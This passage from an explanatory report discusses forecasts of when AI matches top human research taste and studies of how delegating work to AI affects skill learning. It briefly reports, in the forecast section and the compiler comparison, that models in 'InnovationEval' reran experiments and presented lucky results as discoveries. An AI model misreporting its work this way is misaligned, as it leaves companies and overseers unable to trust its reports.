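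Others have recently moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz presents these revisions as part of the response to METR's report, so they are not independent support for it, and a serious error in the report would weaken several forecasts at once.

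### How long human taste stays scarce

Companies can copy a model cheaply, so human taste in AI research would lose most of its scarcity soon after a model matched the best researchers. Based on the forecasts, this would happen between a few months and about two years after December 2026.

| Forecast | When top human taste stops being scarce in AI research | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
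| Lifland and colleagues | Probably during 2027 | A new METR estimate, at Anthropic or another company |
| OpenAI's goal | About March 2028 | Whether agents take over high-level planning |
| Clark | Probably by the end of 2028 | A model whose training nobody directed |
| The model with TasteVal's trend | Before late 2028, in the median case | TasteVal results for new models, or a similar test of problem choice |
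| Tadepalli | No date, but possibly much later in other fields | Evidence on how much experimental compute contributed |

Ordinary taste would stop being scarce before excellent taste, but perhaps not long before. AI would need just under two doublings to go from the median researcher's taste to 3.7 times as much, which is about 15 index points at Kokotajlo's rate or 9 at TasteVal's. If the index rises by 29 points a year, as METR estimates for Anthropic, that takes roughly four to six months. At the older pace of 15 points a year, it takes seven to twelve. Either pace would leave very little time for a researcher who planned to stay useful by moving from average to excellent taste. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI had already reached the median researcher's taste by September 2026.

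These periods could be too short if companies cannot trust what their AI researchers report. A company will not rely on AI researchers alone while they present lucky results from reruns as discoveries, as both models did in InnovationEval. Better taste would not solve that problem, so people might keep jobs checking results even after they lose their advantage in choosing experiments.

Testing how well several generations of models choose research problems would do the most to narrow the range of forecasts. If models soon matched researchers at choosing between proposals, and the chosen projects turned out well, the 2027 dates would look much more likely. If their choices stayed close to chance while TasteVal scores kept rising, people would probably keep choosing the problems for longer than the AI Futures Project expects. This evidence may be hard to get in time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues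 (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

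## How researchers learn taste, and what delegation does to learning

As long as companies need people to choose research problems, new researchers have to learn how. Talent helps, but people mostly acquire taste by making many decisions, seeing how they turn out, and working near others who already have good judgment. How fast they learn depends largely on how soon they get feedback.

### Fast and slow feedback

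A researcher who designs an experiment often knows within days whether it was informative. When she chooses a project, she may wait months for the result, and a failure could still be bad luck. Suppose she makes 60 decisions a year about experiments and three about projects, and is right 60 per cent of the time on both, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. She would need about 100 results before her record was clearly better than guessing, which would take 20 months for experiments and 33 years for projects.

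Researchers can't learn problem choice just by counting successes. They have to work out why each project went as it did and draw on other people's experience. A mentor helps most, because the advice comes immediately and with reasons. Those reasons may be more useful than the verdict, since the experienced researchers in the TASTE study agreed in their judgments of ordinary pairs of proposals barely more often than chance. Papers offer many more examples, but they leave out most failed projects.

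In *You And Your Research*, Hamming (1986) described what he had learned from 30 years among the scientists at Bell Labs. He compared knowledge to compound interest because the more people know, the faster they learn, so a small difference in daily effort leads to a large difference in knowledge over a career. He also thought great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead with it but doubt it enough to notice its faults.

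According to *You and Your Research*, a summary of Hamming's talk of the same title, he considered a problem important only if the scientist had a reasonable way to attack it, however much a solution would matter. He estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 great problems in mind, and drop everything else when they learn a technique that might solve one. He kept Friday afternoons free for such questions. A researcher who compares each new technique with twenty problems makes many small judgements between the few large ones she acts on. But Hamming relied on biographies, conversations and memory, which tend to favour people who succeeded.

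### Four steps around an experiment

A researcher can also learn more from each decision. In the arithmetic project, she might do the following with the run that holds back the hardest problems until the end:

1. Before the run, she writes down the score she expects, say 61, and how sure she is.
2. She writes down why. She thinks the earlier gain came from the model having just seen hard problems, and a score near 57 would change her mind.
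3. Before asking her mentor which run to do next, she predicts the answer and the reasons for it. If the mentor disagrees with her, she repeats the mentor's argument in her own words until the mentor accepts her version.
4. Afterwards, she compares the result with her prediction and decides whether a miss came from luck, a mistake in carrying out the run, or a wrong belief.

Without the written prediction, she could see a score of 57 and feel she had expected it. Hamming mentions that Darwin wrote down every fact that seemed to contradict his beliefs, because otherwise he forgot it. The routine is supported by experience rather than trials, but it takes only a few minutes per run.

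### The argument about lost apprenticeship

Novices used to make many of these decisions as part of routine work. Someone who writes the sorting script has to decide what makes a problem difficult, and someone who debugs a stalled run learns what can go wrong. If agents do this work, fewer people may develop the judgement needed to direct them.

In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) argues that junior lawyers who review AI drafts instead of writing their own need the skill that drafting used to build. An experienced lawyer can see that a memorandum has missed an important precedent because she once made that mistake and someone corrected her, but a junior who has only reviewed drafts has no such memory.

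Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, applies the argument to research taste in Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026). A colleague's doctoral student had used a mathematically elegant method that brought no improvement. When asked why, the student did not know, because an AI had suggested the method. Zhang accepts that an editor can judge articles without writing any, but points out that the editor was once a reporter. He also does not expect students to refuse AI for the sake of practice, since institutions reward output and the students' competitors will use AI.

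Researchers may also have less contact with experienced people. OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for help with broken experiments less often, and firms that adopt AI have been hiring fewer junior employees.

Compilers give a reason to doubt that losing a skill to delegation always matters. Programmers who started with FORTRAN never practised placing instructions on a memory drum, and most of them didn't need to, because the compiler did it reliably. Losing a skill matters when people still have to catch the machine's errors or work without it. AI agents that rerun an experiment and present a lucky result as a discovery are not yet as reliable as compilers.

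### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic tested part of this worry in a randomised trial, reported by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python every week for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

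Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors, some of them on topics in the quiz. They probably learned by fixing these errors.

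Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
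| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, as good as the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. This suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but the groups are tiny and the trial did not assign people to these habits. Those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with.

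The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it shows little about skill a year later. It tested knowledge of one library, not taste. Reading and debugging code are skills for checking an agent's work, so the trial is better evidence about how well future researchers will check that work than about how well they will choose problems.

### Follow-ups and contrary results

Later experiments have mostly found the same gap between assisted work and unaided skill. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh and Vassar analysed 55 computing students who solved three problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher than the search group on the code (89 per cent against 69) but lower on questions about their work two days later (39 per cent against 52). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken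 in less initially. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant gave up more readily and did worse once it was removed.

A three-month trial with patent lawyers comes closest to testing judgement. At the end, all the lawyers had to correct a draft full of errors without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used AI during the trial showed better judgement than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them had strong scores and more had weak ones. David Autor, who led the paper, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI makes performance more equal but skill less equal.

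If that holds in research, AI will add to the taste of people who already have it and do little for the average beginner, which would make taste scarcer. But the evidence on juniors is limited. Only 24 of them took the unaided test, and seven of those had worked without AI, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, which gives the seniors' gain as 0.45 standard deviations. Google also supplied the tool, paid for the study and employed Autor's six co-authors.

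Other results are more encouraging:

- *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which those who had used an AI code generator did not do significantly worse without it, either at once or a week later.
- Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with an AI writing tool can improve people's writing even though they put in less effort.
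- Law students who used AI early in a task did better at a later stage without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much legal work, and that the effect of relying on AI for years is unknown.

What the AI does seems to explain part of the disagreement. People tend to learn when they make the attempt and the AI comments on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand school pupils, in which a standard GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores by 17 per cent on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation while the AI judged and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard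 deviation.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, though people who were improving quickly for other reasons could show some of the same signs. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no clear slowdown among contestants who had qualified for elite competitions that ban AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who rely on AI to solve their practice problems, but not those who use it to help them practise.

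### Whether cheap experiments could teach taste sooner

The reply to the apprenticeship argument is that agents shorten the wait for feedback. Suppose a novice needs three days to code an experiment and one day to run it, and an agent cuts the coding to half a day. Suppose also that projects take two months instead of four. In a year of 240 working days, she would get this much feedback:

| Decision | Results in a year | Time to collect 100 |
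| --- | --- | --- |
| Next experiment, without agents | 60 | 20 months |
| Next experiment, with agents | 160 | 7.5 months |
| Next project, without agents | 3 | 33 years |
| Next project, with agents | 6 | 17 years |

She could learn experimental taste in well under half the time, whereas problem choice would still depend on mentors and careful reviews.

The faster schedule also needs more computing power. At 40 GPU-hours a run, 160 experiments take 6,400 GPU-hours instead of 2,400. If the novice's allowance stays at 2,400, she gets 60 results a year however fast the agents write code. If the laboratory lets only its best judge choose the large experiments, nobody else gets any practice choosing them. The novice also has to make the decisions herself, because if an agent picks each run and explains the outcome, she can see 160 results without deciding anything.

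Board games offer some evidence for the reply. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, the players made significantly better decisions and more often chose moves that nobody had played before. Yao cites a finding that training with computers raised chess players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

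In both games, a program can evaluate any move immediately, but players still have to compete without help. Novice researchers could now use a model in a similar way to practise choosing experiments on problems with a clear score, because the best model does this at least as well as experts. They have no comparable model to learn from when choosing problems, although companies have begun training models to judge ideas.

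None of these studies measured research taste. The field still lacks a trial that gives some new researchers agents for a year, has others work largely without them, and then compares how well the two groups choose experiments and projects unaided.

### What students, supervisors and laboratories could change

A student who is learning a new method could try it herself first and ask the AI for explanations instead of answers. In Anthropic's trial, the people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. The student could delegate work she already understands, and write down what she expects before opening any agent's results.

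Supervisors can no longer infer from good work that a student understands it. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with open-source projects. One mentor had picked an applicant who wrote a sound proposal but turned out not to know basic tools. Mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something, but they could ask newcomers why they had chosen an approach and how they had checked it. Mentors can use such questions both to test understanding and to teach. The questions work best face to face, since one mentor who asked contributors to explain a change got an AI-generated reply. They also take time, and one organisation left the programme because AI had made mentoring too much work.

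Laboratories decide whether supervisors have that time and whether novices get to practise. A laboratory could reserve some GPU-hours for experiments that junior staff choose. It could also have them predict the results of experiments it has already run, which gives feedback in minutes and uses no GPU time. Predicting the outcomes of old project proposals would give similar practice in choosing problems, where feedback is otherwise slowest. Models predicted much better after reading such records, though nobody knows how much people would gain. The patent law firm SLW has built something similar for new lawyers, and its *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path* describes simulated cases in which they can make mistakes without consequences.

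It is less clear whether beginners should start without AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal for medical trainees to become competent without AI, then learn to be sceptical of its output, and then use it under supervision. Its proposers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from medical training. A large laboratory could study the question among researchers by randomising when new staff get agents and testing them later. At TasteVal's cost of about $9,100 per human attempt, testing 40 people once would cost about $365,000, though a group that small would reveal only a large difference.
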